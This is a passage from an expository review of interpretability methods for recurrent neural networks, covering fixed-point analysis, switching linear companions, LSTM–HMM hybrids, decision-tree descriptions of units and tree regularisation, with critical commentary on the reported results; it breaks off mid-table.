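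Networks trained on Yelp star ratings used a plane in hidden-state space, rather than the single line from one star to five that one might expect. One direction roughly tracked whether a word was good or bad and the other how strong it was, so "okay" counted as evidence for three stars instead of having no effect.

Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes without looking at the networks, by counting how often each word appeared in each class and working out how many dimensions were needed to describe those counts. Two dimensions were enough for both the three news topics and the star ratings. The match also depends on training settings, because a strong penalty on large weights can flatten the shape further.

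### Sorting requests by intent

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, January 2026) extended the approach to short requests for a voice assistant. The first dataset, SNIPS, has seven equally common intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The hidden state started in the middle and moved outwards, ending in a different region for each intent. K-means with seven clusters gave silhouette scores of about 0.5 for all the states along the way and 0.72 to 0.81 for the final ones.

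By Aitken and colleagues' rule, seven classes should give six dimensions, but networks with 20 hidden units needed only four or five to cover 95% of the variation. This is consistent with the softmax argument, which gives only an upper limit. For example, output weights can separate seven groups arranged around a circle, which needs only two dimensions.

The fixed points did not match the intents either. One GRU had three stable points and four saddles, and one plain network had five stable points and 16 saddles. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues suggest that the hidden state passes a hierarchy of saddles as the network reads a sentence. However, they located these points with zero input and left the effect of the words for later work, so the role of the fixed points is still a guess, although the clusters are well established.

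The second dataset, ATIS, contains questions about air travel, nearly three quarters of which have the same intent, asking about flights. A GRU with 64 units classified 93.7% of questions correctly but failed on many rare intents. To find out why, the researchers used the silhouette score to measure how well each intent's final states separated from those of the other intents. They also measured how closely each intent's output weights pointed towards the centre of its states, where 1 means the same direction. In the table, F1 combines the share of the network's predictions that were right with the share of true cases it found.

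| Intent | Training examples | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Flight number | 12 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

The network did poorly on both measures for questions about meals. It grouped questions about flight numbers together, but the output weights for that intent pointed in a different direction, so retraining only the output layer might fix it. This diagnosis is more useful than a low score, but it rests on only eight test questions about flight numbers and six about meals. One rare intent scored well on both measures and still had an F1 of 0.55.

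### Training a linear companion with the network

The usual analysis leaves a researcher with a list of fixed points and no rule for choosing between them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the nearest one at each step, which need not be the best. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, instead trained a second model alongside the network. This companion has its own state, $a_t$, and at each step a small neural network $E$ picks the point around which to linearise:

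$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = e_t + J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + B(e_t)\,x_t$$

The matrices $J$ and $B$ are the recurrent network's derivatives at $e_t$, so the companion's only additional weights are those in $E$. It is a switching linear model because each update is linear but the linear rule can change from step to step. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms: the network's error on the task, the companion's error on the task, how far $e_t$ is from being a fixed point, and the distance between the two models' states.

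Smith and colleagues measured the difference between the linear prediction and the network's real state, relative to that state's size, and averaged it over ten training runs. On two artificial tasks, the companion's error was much lower than the usual method's, even though the companion ran through each whole sequence on its own. The usual method received the network's true state before every step because it would otherwise have drifted away from that state.

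However, the two errors come from different networks, and training with a companion can change what the network learns. On the three-bit memory task, an ordinary GRU with 100 units learned stable points with saddles between them, as Sussillo and Barak's network did. A GRU of the same size trained with a companion learned eight points that were only just stable, even when it started from the weights of an ordinary GRU that had already been trained. The companion's accuracy on this task therefore shows that a network can become easier to approximate, but it doesn't show that the companion explains the ordinary GRU.

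In the other artificial task, the network received two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one to add up. Training with the companion made little difference to the solution. The network used a separate line of fixed points for each cue. The vector that determines how much of an input enters the running total, $\ell$ in the sentiment formula, was nearly at right angles to the signal the network had to ignore.

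They also put the pair inside a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The companion ended up using a single linear rule for every step of all 2,296 trials, and a version trained without a companion also had a single linear system. With only one rule, the companion is about as transparent as it can be. When the rule changes during a sequence, a person can analyse each linear update, but a neural network still determines which one applies.

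### Noise and changing inputs

Fixed-point analysis works best when the input is brief or weak enough for the network to settle near a fixed point. But the hidden state can stay far from any fixed point and still follow the linear approximation around one. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce waves at 51 frequencies, each set by its own input. The state circled at a distance from a fixed point, yet the eigenvalues at that point predicted the frequency well. However, each input was constant, and they included it when searching for the fixed points.

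A network reading text receives a new input at every step, whereas a fixed point for zero input describes what the network would do if the words stopped. That is informative for a sentiment classifier, which mostly keeps a running total of the evidence. Aitken and colleagues note that predicting the next word or translating requires more than adding up evidence, so there is less reason to expect the same analysis to explain a language model. Sussillo and Barak mention allowing inputs to change during the analysis as a possible extension.

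In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) found that networks imitating HMMs settled at a single fixed point without noise but moved around loops with noise. The fixed point therefore did not explain the behaviour the networks had learned.

One alternative is to fit a linear model to the whole recorded path. *Convergent neural dynamical systems for task control in artificial networks* does this, partly because fixed points are hard to find in input-driven networks. The fitted model describes the path the network took, but its matrices come from the recorded activity, not from the network's weights.

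Researchers can also linearise the network around any state it visits, as *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* does for simulated agents that track smells. The linear rule still comes from the network's weights. Away from a fixed point, though, it also contains a constant term, so the state can keep moving along a direction whose eigenvalue is 1.

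## Joining an LSTM to a hidden Markov model

A linear approximation shows how the hidden state moves, but a person still has to interpret its positions. The states of a hidden Markov model (HMM) are easier to interpret. In 2016, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez published two papers with the same title on joining LSTMs to HMMs to make at least part of the combined model interpretable. Krakovna added further experiments in her doctoral dissertation, *Building Interpretable Models* (2016).

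A hidden Markov model (HMM) can be fitted to the states of a trained LSTM, or the two models can be combined in a hybrid where they predict the next character together. The HMM is trained before the LSTM in the sequential hybrid and at the same time as the LSTM in the joint hybrid.

### Earlier hybrids in speech recognition

Speech engineers had combined neural networks with HMMs since at least the early 1990s, to make recognition more accurate. Bourlard and Morgan, in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, describe the usual arrangement. The recogniser cuts speech into about 100 slices per second, and an HMM whose states stand for speech sounds finds the most likely sequence of sounds and words. To do this, the HMM needs $p(x \mid q)$, which measures how readily state $q$ produces slice $x$. A network trained to classify slices gives the reverse, the probability of each state given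 the slice. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

$$\frac{P(q \mid x)}{P(q)} = \frac{p(x \mid q)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose the network gives the sound "s" a probability of 0.30 for some slice, and "s" makes up 5% of the training speech. Dividing 0.30 by 0.05 gives 6, so the slice is six times as likely when the speaker is saying "s" as it is on average. The divisor $p(x)$ is the same for every state, so it does not affect which sequence scores highest.

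In a tandem system, the network's probabilities become extra input features for the HMM. *Revisiting Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust ASR* (Vinyals, Ravuri and Povey, 2012) did this with a recurrent network of 1,000 units. On spoken digits without background noise, it lowered the share of wrong words from 1.60% to 0.70%. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez cite a different paper for the tandem approach, *Recurrent Neural Networks for Noise Reduction in Robust ASR* (Maas, Le and colleagues, 2012). But the network in that paper removes noise from the sound features, and a tandem system appears only as a comparison.

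In these speech systems, the network passes information to the HMM, which produces the final output. Engineers define the HMM's states as speech sounds, so the states have names from the start. In Krakovna and Doshi-Velez's hybrids, the HMM instead passes information to the LSTM's output layer, and the HMM's states start without names.

### Fitting the HMM by sampling

If someone knew the state at every character, they could estimate the HMM's tables by counting. If they knew the tables, they could work out which states were likely. At the beginning neither is known, so Krakovna and Doshi-Velez gave every character a random state and then repeated two steps:

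1. Hold the tables fixed and draw a new state for every character.
2. Hold the states fixed and draw new tables based on the counts.

For the first step they used forward filtering, backward sampling, which Rao and Teh (2012), in *Fast MCMC sampling for Markov jump processes and extensions*, set out in an appendix. The forward pass computes the belief state $b_t$ at each character. The algorithm draws the last state from the last belief state and then works backwards. If the state at step $t+1$ came out as $j$, the probability of state $i$ at step $t$ is proportional to

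$$b_t(i)\, T_{ij}$$

The two-state HMM from the first section shows why the backward pass matters. After the symbol x, the belief in state A was 0.765. Suppose y comes next and the algorithm draws B as the state that emitted it. The weights at the first step are then $0.765 \times 0.1 = 0.077$ for A and $0.235 \times 0.8 = 0.188$ for B. The probability of A drops to about 0.29, because A rarely leads to B.

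In the second step, the algorithm counts how often each state follows each other state. It adds a small constant to every count, then draws a new row of transition probabilities for each state from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of probabilities close to the proportions in the counts. *Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (2022) uses a constant of one. If A followed A 90 times and B followed A 10 times, the new probability of staying in A would average $91/102 \approx 0.89$ and would usually fall within about 0.03 of that average. The algorithm draws the emission probabilities in the same way, from counts of the characters each state emitted.

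Krakovna and Doshi-Velez used only the forward pass to score an HMM on new text, because the backward pass would have given the model the characters it was supposed to predict.

### An HMM fitted to the states of a trained LSTM

The first design is meant to summarise the LSTM without modifying it. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez wanted to describe the changes inside the network. They mention earlier work by Che and others, who treated an LSTM as a black box by fitting decision trees to its output probabilities.

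The researchers trained a two-layer LSTM and recorded its state vector at every character. They then fitted a 20-state HMM in which each state emits a whole vector instead of a character. The vectors from each state follow a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean vector and a matrix that specifies how the coordinates vary together. They used k-means clusters of the vectors as starting states, which sped up the fitting. To predict characters, they built an emission table from the characters that occurred with each state in the training text.

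They chose 20 states because 20 principal components captured almost all the variation in the LSTM's state vectors. This is a weak reason, since the number of directions in which points vary is a poor guide to how many clusters they form. Points in a plane, for example, can form any number of clusters.

The HMM fitted to the LSTM's state vectors predicted text poorly. On Shakespeare its predictive log-likelihood was −2.74, compared with −2.50 for a 20-state HMM fitted directly to the characters and −2.69 for one with only 10 states. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, it scored −2.58, compared with −2.28 for the 20-state character HMM. Its predictions also got worse as fitting continued. Krakovna suspects that the HMM was overfitting to the state vectors, which made it worse at predicting characters.

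That explanation is plausible. On the Penn Treebank the vectors had 100 coordinates, and a full Gaussian over them has 5,150 parameters, or about 103,000 for 20 states. The fitting favours states that describe the vectors well, whether or not the differences between those states help predict the next character.

However, the comparison does not directly show whether the HMM describes the LSTM. A surrogate should make the same predictions as the network it imitates, including the wrong ones. The papers do not compare the two sets of predictions or give the score of the two-layer LSTM. An HMM of this kind also assumes that the network moves between a small number of distinct regions. Torre and colleagues found clusters in networks they had trained to imitate HMMs, but a network trained on Shakespeare may not have any.

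### Adding the belief state to the output layer

In the sequential hybrid, the HMM reads the text first and produces a belief state $b_t$ at every character. The LSTM reads the same text separately and produces its hidden state $h_t$. The two meet only in the output layer:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \operatorname{softmax}(V h_t + C\, b_t)$$

The matrix $C$ has one column for each HMM state and one row for each character. Its columns are easy to interpret. For example, if a state's column has a 3 in the row for a space and the HMM gives that state a probability of 0.8, the state adds 2.4 to the space's score. This multiplies the odds of a space by about 11 relative to a character whose score the HMM leaves unchanged.

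The LSTM's scores multiply the odds in the same way, so they can strengthen or cancel anything the HMM contributes. During training, the LSTM receives an error signal mainly where the combined prediction is poor. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez describe this as filling in the gaps in the HMM's performance, and they expected a smaller LSTM to be enough. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) kept this division of roles in a later hybrid of an HMM and a GRU.

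For the joint hybrid, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez rewrote the HMM as a component that gradient descent could train along with the LSTM, so the prediction error changes the HMM's tables too. Training took about ten times as long as for the sequential hybrid. In the sequential hybrid, the sampler fits the HMM as a model of the text, independently of the LSTM, whereas the joint hybrid's HMM is trained to help the LSTM and need not be a good model of the text by itself.

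### Results on text

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez used about 1 million characters of Shakespeare and 5 million each of Linux source code and the Penn Treebank. Their LSTMs had one layer of 5, 10, 15 or 20 units. The table shows the predictive log-likelihood on held-out text for the smallest and largest LSTMs, as given in Krakovna's dissertation.

| Text | LSTM units | LSTM alone | Sequential, 10 HMM states | Sequential, 20 HMM states | Joint, 10 HMM states |
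|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 5 | −2.41 | −2.30 | −2.26 | −2.21 |
| Shakespeare | 20 | −2.03 | −2.05 | −2.02 | −1.97 |
| Linux | 5 | −2.54 | −2.33 | −2.25 | −2.35 |
| Linux | 20 | −1.88 | −1.87 | −1.85 | −1.90 |
| Penn Treebank | 5 | −2.22 | −2.14 | −2.06 | −2.08 |
| Penn Treebank | 20 | −1.72 | −1.72 | −1.71 | −1.73 |

Adding an HMM clearly helped a five-unit LSTM, but the benefit mostly disappeared at 20 units. On Shakespeare, the sequential hybrid with 10 HMM states did slightly worse than the LSTM alone at both 15 and 20 units, although Krakovna and Doshi-Velez write that the hybrid did a bit better than an LSTM of the same size on all three texts. The tables give no spread over repeated runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

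They also conclude that joint training helps more on small data sets, because the joint hybrid did better than the sequential one on Shakespeare and worse on the two larger texts. On Shakespeare, the joint hybrid with 10 HMM states was ahead at all four sizes, by 0.07 to 0.10. On Linux, it was behind at all four, by 0.02 to 0.04. The Penn Treebank results fit this claim less well, since the joint hybrid was ahead by 0.06 with five units, level with ten, and behind by 0.01 with 20.

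The training scores offer some support for the idea. On Shakespeare, the 20-unit LSTM scored −1.83 on its training text and −2.03 on held-out text, a gap of 0.20. The joint hybrid scored −1.88 and −1.97, a gap of 0.09. The hybrid fitted the training text less closely but generalised better. This is most useful when there is little text to learn from, though only one of the three texts was small.

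The joint results also changed between versions of the first paper. In the June 2016 version, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez reported −3.02 on Shakespeare for a joint hybrid with ten LSTM units and concluded that joint hybrids did worse than LSTMs of the same size. That score was well below the −2.69 of a 10-state HMM alone, although the hybrid contained such an HMM. The revised paper gives −2.12 for the same model without explaining the change, while the scores of the plain LSTMs stayed the same. The most likely cause is a fault in the original code or training, so the evidence for joint training comes from a design that was hard to get working.

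### Counting the parameters

A hybrid has more parameters than an LSTM with the same number of units, so comparing them by units favours the hybrid. Krakovna gives the formula for the published counts. An LSTM with $n$ units and an alphabet of $m$ characters has

$$n(8n+3) + 2nm$$

parameters. The Shakespeare text has 65 characters, so a ten-unit LSTM has $830 + 1{,}300 = 2{,}130$. A hybrid with $k$ HMM states adds $mk$ numbers for the matrix $C$.

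This count leaves out the HMM's own $mk$ emission probabilities and $k^2$ transition probabilities. With ten states on the Shakespeare data, these add $650 + 100 = 750$ numbers. The table shows both counts for models of similar size.

| Shakespeare model | Published count | Count with HMM tables | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 10 units | 2,130 | 2,130 | −2.23 |
| Sequential, 5 units and 10 states | 1,515 | 2,265 | −2.30 |
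| Sequential, 5 units and 20 states | 2,165 | 3,865 | −2.26 |
| Joint, 5 units and 10 states | 1,515 | 2,265 | −2.21 |
| LSTM, 15 units | 3,795 | 3,795 | −2.10 |

By the published parameter counts, the sequential hybrid with 20 HMM states is about as large as the ten-unit LSTM and scores slightly worse. With the HMM's tables included, it is about as large as the 15-unit LSTM and scores much worse. The joint hybrid scores only 0.02 better than the ten-unit LSTM, with 29% fewer parameters by the published count but 6% more by the full count. A joint hybrid with 15 units and ten states did a little better by the full count, matching the 20-unit LSTM's score of −2.03 with 5,195 parameters instead of 5,860.

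The published counts for joint hybrids with 10 and 20 LSTM units don't fit the formula. They match hybrids with 20 HMM states, although the tables list 10. Either the counts are wrong or those models had larger HMMs than stated, so the comparison here excludes them.

Krakovna accepts that a hybrid and an LSTM with the same number of parameters perform about equally well, but argues that the hybrid's additional output weights are easier to interpret than the weight matrices inside an LSTM. This is a better argument than the one from accuracy, because a column of $C$ has a readable meaning once someone has named the HMM state. Its strength depends on how much the hybrid relies on the HMM. A small gain from adding the HMM does not show that this reliance is small, since a trained hybrid could use the HMM heavily for predictions that an LSTM could have learned to make alone. Setting $C$ to zero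 in a trained hybrid and measuring the drop in score would test the reliance directly, but the papers report no such ablation.

### What each part learned

To see what the HMM and the LSTM track in sequential hybrids with ten LSTM units, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez printed the same passage twice. They coloured each character by its HMM state in one copy and by the k-means cluster of the LSTM's state vector in the other, using ten clusters to match the ten HMM states.

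| Text | HMM states | LSTM clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | Spaces; punctuation and ends of words; some vowels | Spaces; punctuation other than commas; some letters "y" and "o" |
| Linux | Comments and indentation; other spaces; punctuation and brackets | Comments, spaces between words and spaces at the start of lines; indentation; opening brackets; closing brackets |
| Penn Treebank | Spaces; the marker that replaces rare words; some vowels and apostrophes | Spaces with some letters; the rare-word marker with some letters |

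Krakovna and Doshi-Velez conclude that the LSTM and the HMM learn complementary features. They say that on Shakespeare, the LSTM did not pick up vowels or all the punctuation because the HMM already had. On the Penn Treebank, the LSTM's clusters mixed spaces and the rare-word marker with ordinary letters, while the HMM separated them cleanly.

The HMM and the LSTM differed most clearly on brackets in the Linux code. The HMM put brackets in the same state as other punctuation, while the LSTM placed opening and closing brackets in different clusters. This distinction helps prediction because different characters tend to follow opening and closing brackets. Elsewhere the two models overlapped a good deal. Both tracked spaces in all three texts and comments in the Linux code.

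The pictures don't show that the HMM caused the LSTM to ignore vowels. A ten-unit LSTM trained without the HMM might ignore them too, but the papers don't show clusters for one. K-means clusters, like principal components, can also miss a feature that the LSTM stores in small variations of its hidden state. Counting how often each HMM state coincided with each LSTM cluster over the whole text would have measured the overlap without relying on selected passages.

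These pictures come only from the sequential hybrid. The joint hybrid gave the best results on Shakespeare, but there are no coloured passages to show whether its HMM states are still readable.

### Decision trees for single units

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also looked at the LSTM's units one at a time, but wanted a more systematic method than Karpathy and colleagues' inspection by eye. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the unit's value from the last ten characters. A tree might first check whether the latest character is a space, then whether the one before it is a digit, and so on until it reaches a predicted value. The fitting algorithm chooses each check to make the unit's values within each branch as similar as possible.

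Others had already fitted trees to hidden units in networks without recurrence. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, fitted a tree to every unit, with the previous layer's outputs as inputs. He then substituted the rules for each layer into those for the next to get rules for the whole network. This required units that were nearly always at 0 or 1. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) describes another early method that worked only for networks with a single hidden layer, and an extension to deeper networks that became too slow with many inputs. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez used their trees only to describe what each unit responds to, not to replace the network with rules.

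Most of the ten units in the Linux hybrid tracked comment characters, while most in the Penn Treebank hybrid tracked spaces and numbers. Many units responded to several kinds of character, such as vowels and numbers. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez take the Linux result as a sign that the network spreads information about comments over many units. If so, labelling each unit separately would not reveal how the LSTM handles comments.

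Krakovna had hoped that units in a hybrid would be simpler than units in a plain LSTM, because the HMM would make part of the prediction, but the trees were about the same size for both. With ten LSTM units on Shakespeare, the average tree size was 19.2 for the plain LSTM and 17.8 for the hybrid with ten HMM states. On Linux, the averages were 17.2 and 18.8. Both differences were small compared with the variation between units. A hybrid can need fewer LSTM units for a given score, at least among very small models, but each unit is as complicated as one in a plain LSTM.

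Tree size is an imperfect measure of how readable a unit is. It depends partly on when the fitting algorithm stops adding questions, and the papers do not report how accurately the trees predict the units, so a small tree may be a poor description. The published example trees also replace large or unintuitive splits with dots, which makes them look tidier than the full trees. A tree whose input is only ten characters cannot explain a unit whose value depends on an opening quotation mark 200 characters back.

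Nobody tested whether any of these methods helped a reader. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) summarises Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification of evaluations into tests with experts on a real task, tests with other people on a simpler task, and measurements that need no people. Tree size is a measurement of the last kind. The researchers labelled the colours themselves. A simple test would have been to show people coloured text and ask them to predict the colours in a new passage, or where the model would make mistakes.

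The models were also very small. Karpathy and colleagues' best LSTM for Linux code typically gave the right character a probability of about 0.43, while the best hybrid reached about 0.16. The data were not identical, but the difference is large enough to show that the hybrids lacked most of the structure that a good character model learns. The HMM's benefit was already fading at 20 LSTM units, so there is little reason to expect a ten-state HMM to help an LSTM with hundreds of units.

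### Artificial data with known states

Krakovna also tested the sequential and joint hybrids on artificial sequences, where she knew which information was useful. A process moved back and forth along a row of five hidden states. Each state could switch on three of seven visible features, each with probability 0.5. The models had to predict a separate output of 0 or 1. In one data set the output depended on whether the process was in the middle state, in another on two of the visible features, and in the last on both the state and the features.

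All the LSTMs in the table had five units according to the text of the dissertation's comparison, and the HMMs had five states.

 The dissertation's table lists ten units for the joint hybrid, but its parameter count fits five.

| Output depends on | HMM | LSTM | Sequential hybrid | Joint hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | −0.47 | −0.51 | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| Visible features | −0.59 | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
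| Both | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.53 | −0.54 |

The sequential hybrid came close to the better of its two parts on the first two data sets and beat both parts on the third. Krakovna also tried LSTMs with more units, and they did no better, so the hybrid's extra size does not explain the result. This makes the result stronger evidence than the coloured text that the two parts complement each other.

The test favoured the hybrid in other ways. An HMM had generated the data, and the hybrid's HMM had the same number of states. Krakovna also tried several strengths for the two influences and reported the setting in which the HMM and the LSTM performed differently. At some other settings, all the models scored the same.

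### Predicting heartbeats

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez were partly motivated by health care, so they also tested their models on recordings from intensive care. The data came from a 2014 competition that Moody, Moody and Silva set up to encourage better ways of locating heartbeats in recordings from bedside monitors (*Robust Detection of Heart Beats in Multimodal Data*, 2014). The monitors record the heart's electrical activity and other signals. The models received six features at each time step and predicted whether a heartbeat was happening, with a tolerance of 150 milliseconds.

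In one experiment, the models learned from part of a single patient's recording and predicted later heartbeats of the same patient. In another, they learned from 15 patients and predicted the heartbeats of five others. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez tried both the original continuous features and a version that reduced each feature to a few discrete values. The table gives the scores for ten LSTM units and ten HMM states. A 50/50 guess would score −0.69.

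| Patients | Features | HMM | LSTM | Sequential hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Discrete | −0.68 | −0.33 | −0.39 |
| One | Continuous | −0.34 | −0.63 | −0.33 |
| Several | Discrete | −0.60 | −0.58 | −0.61 |
| Several | Continuous | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.54 |

For the single patient, discrete features made the LSTM much better and the HMM much worse. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez call this curious but do not explain it. Reducing a feature to a few values can only remove information, so the LSTM's poor score on continuous features was probably due to a training problem, such as inputs on unsuitable scales. In that case, the hybrid's large lead over the LSTM on those features is weak evidence that joining the two models helps.

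The dissertation reports results for more patients, using binary features. Krakovna chose the three patients with the most uneven heartbeats. A plain LSTM had the best score for each of them and for the group of several patients. The gap was largest for the second patient, where the best LSTM scored −0.157 and the best hybrid −0.28. The HMM's predictions often got worse during fitting. Krakovna suggests this may be because the HMM treats the six features as independent once the state is known, whereas vital signs tend to vary together.

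On continuous features, the HMM alone scored within 0.01 of the hybrid for the single patient and equalled it for the group. A doctor who wanted a model they could inspect would have had little reason to add the LSTM, since the ten-state HMM was almost as accurate and had no unlabelled units.

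## Later hybrids and recurrent networks trained to be simple

In Krakovna and Doshi-Velez's hybrids, a person could interpret the HMM but not the LSTM paired with it. Later researchers changed the recurrent network itself so that less of it needed explaining. Some gave it the structure of an HMM, some trained it to behave like a small decision tree, and others limited what it could remember.

### An HMM built from network layers

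The belief update of an HMM is already a recurrent update, with the belief state as the hidden state. Baucum, Khojandi and Papamarkou (2020), in *Hidden Markov models as recurrent neural networks*, built it from ordinary layers. One layer multiplies the belief state by the transition table, which gives a predicted probability $\hat b(j)$ for each state $j$. The network then has to multiply $\hat b(j)$ by the probability that state $j$ emits the symbol that arrived. An ordinary layer cannot pick its weights according to the input, so they used one ReLU unit for every pair of state $j$ and symbol $s$:

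$$u_{j,s} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E_j(s)\,\hat b(j) + y_s - 1\big)$$

The input $y_s$ is 1 for the symbol that arrived, which cancels the −1, and 0 for every other symbol. For those other symbols, the sum cannot be above zero because probabilities are at most 1, so the unit outputs zero.

In the two-state example from the first section, the model predicted A with probability 0.55 and B with 0.45 before the first symbol. When x arrives, the unit for A and x outputs $0.8 \times 0.55 = 0.44$. The unit for A and y receives $0.2 \times 0.55 - 1 = -0.89$ and outputs zero. The two units for B output 0.135 and zero. The total is 0.575, the same probability of x as before.

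The network is equivalent to a hidden Markov model (HMM) as long as its tables have no negative entries and every row sums to one. Baucum and colleagues proved that its output is then the HMM's negative log-likelihood. On 27 artificial data sets, models fitted by gradient descent predicted held-out sequences about as well as models fitted by the standard method for HMMs.

The units must also be able to hold any value between 0 and 1, because a belief can take infinitely many values. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) proves that some simpler recurrent networks, such as those whose units can only be 0 or 1, can represent only deterministic automata, in which the current state and symbol determine the next state. Such networks cannot reproduce every HMM.

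### Adding patient data to the HMM

Writing an HMM as a network lets researchers attach other networks and train them all together. Baucum and colleagues did this with records of 426 people with mild cognitive impairment, who took a memory and reasoning test at three to five yearly visits. The HMM had three states, for no, borderline and mild impairment, and emitted one of three matching ranges of test scores. One added network set the starting probabilities from the patient's sex, age, brain shrinkage and level of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. A second used the patient's probability of being in the most impaired state to predict a separate dementia rating.

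Both additions have a single layer and leave the HMM's tables in place. Unlike the 2016 hybrids, this model has no large unlabelled memory beside the HMM.

The model gave the correct range for a patient's last score an average probability of 0.413, compared with 0.371 for an ordinary HMM. Guessing evenly among the three ranges would give 0.333, so neither predicted well. The added networks supplied information that the ordinary HMM did not have, which may account for the whole gain.

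Adding the networks changed the HMM's probability tables more than its accuracy. In the ordinary HMM, a patient in the borderline state had an 82% chance of a borderline score. With the added networks this fell to 55%, and the equivalent figure for mild impairment fell from 84% to 69%. The chance of staying in the same state from one year to the next rose for all three states. Baucum and colleagues conclude that a change in a patient's score is more likely to be a testing error than the ordinary HMM's estimates imply.

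Simulations by Baucum and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. When they generated data in which the score matched the state 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, both fitting methods estimated about 80% in every case. Each simulation had 6,000 observations, while the patient records contain only about 1,800 visits. A table can therefore describe the model exactly and still be wrong about the test's accuracy. They did not test whether clinicians understood the tables or made better decisions with them.

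### Relaxing the constraints

Buys, Bisk and Choi (2018), in *Bridging HMMs and RNNs through Architectural Transformations*, turned an HMM into a recurrent network one design choice at a time. They varied how independent the hidden state is of the symbols, where the softmax goes and which nonlinearities the update uses. Each change makes the model more flexible but removes something a person could interpret.

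- **Independence.** If the moves between states may also depend on the latest word, the model needs a separate transition table for every word, which is 10,000 tables for a vocabulary of 10,000.
- **Softmax.** An HMM averages the predictions of its states. Suppose two states are equally likely, and one emits x with probability 0.99 and the other with 0.5. The HMM gives x a probability of 0.745. A model that averages scores and applies the softmax afterwards gives about 0.91. It can be more confident, but its prediction is no longer what an observer unsure of the state should expect.
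- **Nonlinearity.** The entries of a belief state sum to one, so a high probability for one state leaves little for the others. If each entry passes through its own sigmoid instead, many can be high at once. The model can then represent many more combinations, but its entries are no longer probabilities of being in one state or another.

Chiu and Rush report the two ends of this range on newspaper text. Buys and colleagues' 900-state HMM had a perplexity of 284.6, and their version without the HMM's assumptions had 142.3, both with about 10 million parameters. Much of this gap came from how Buys and colleagues built and trained their HMM, because Chiu and Rush's HMM, with many more states and 11.4 million parameters, reached 125.0 with the assumptions intact.

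Part of Chiu and Rush's improvement came from a neural network that computes the HMM's tables from a learned vector for each state and word. In a version with 16,384 states, replacing this network with freely adjustable tables raised the perplexity from 134 to 169 and the number of parameters from 7.2 million to 423 million. The network does not make the HMM less transparent, because one can compute the tables once and then discard the network.

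Chiu and Rush also divided the 32,768 states of their main model into 128 groups of 256 and let only one group emit each word. Each word therefore narrows the possible states to 256, but a reader still has to distinguish between them.

These constraints would be unnecessary if an ordinary LSTM learned much the same states as an HMM. Liu, Lin and Reid (2020), in *Improving the Performance of the LSTM and HMM Model via Hybridization*, trained both models on Shakespeare and *War and Peace*, with 5 to 50 states or units. The cosine similarity between the HMM's state probabilities and the LSTM's memory ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, and they concluded that an HMM is a suitable approximation of an LSTM.

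This does not follow from the result. The order of an HMM's states is arbitrary, so each state has to be matched to a unit before they can be compared, and Liu and colleagues describe no such matching. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would also have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the models made the same predictions.

### Penalising networks that need a long decision tree

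Wu and colleagues left the network's structure alone and changed what it was trained to do. Their method, tree regularisation, adds a penalty $\Omega(W)$ to the prediction error, where $W$ stands for all the network's weights:

$$\min_W \ \lambda\, \Omega(W) + \text{prediction error}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute $\Omega(W)$ for a network with yes-or-no outputs, they:

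1. run the network on a set of training examples and record its answers;
2. fit a decision tree that predicts those answers from the inputs, and prune branches that don't help on other data;
3. count how many questions the tree asks about each example, and take the average.

They chose the average path length because it counts the steps a person would need to work out a typical prediction by hand. A tree can have many branches for rare cases and still have a low average.

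Gradient descent cannot use this penalty directly, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the tree unchanged but may occasionally replace a whole branch. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with one hidden layer of 25 units, to predict the path length from the main network's weights. Its output changes smoothly with those weights, so its gradient gives a direction for changing each one. They trained it on recent weights from the main network, random weights, and weights from unpenalised training runs.

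They first tried the method on artificial data with 14 yes-or-no features, half of them noise. The correct answer was "yes" when a hidden process was in its first state and the first feature was on. With a strong penalty, the tree for a GRU tested whether features 0 and 3 were on and feature 4 was off. This is close to the true rule, because having feature 3 on and feature 4 off suggests that the process is in its first state. In seven of ten training runs, the tree had exactly the same structure.

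### The medical trees

The medical data covered 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 people with HIV. For the sepsis patients, the network read 35 vital signs and laboratory results each hour and predicted five outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for a ventilator. The table gives the results for ventilation, except for path length, which is the total for all five outcomes. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a patient who needs a ventilator above one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5.

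| Model | AUC | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 32.5 |
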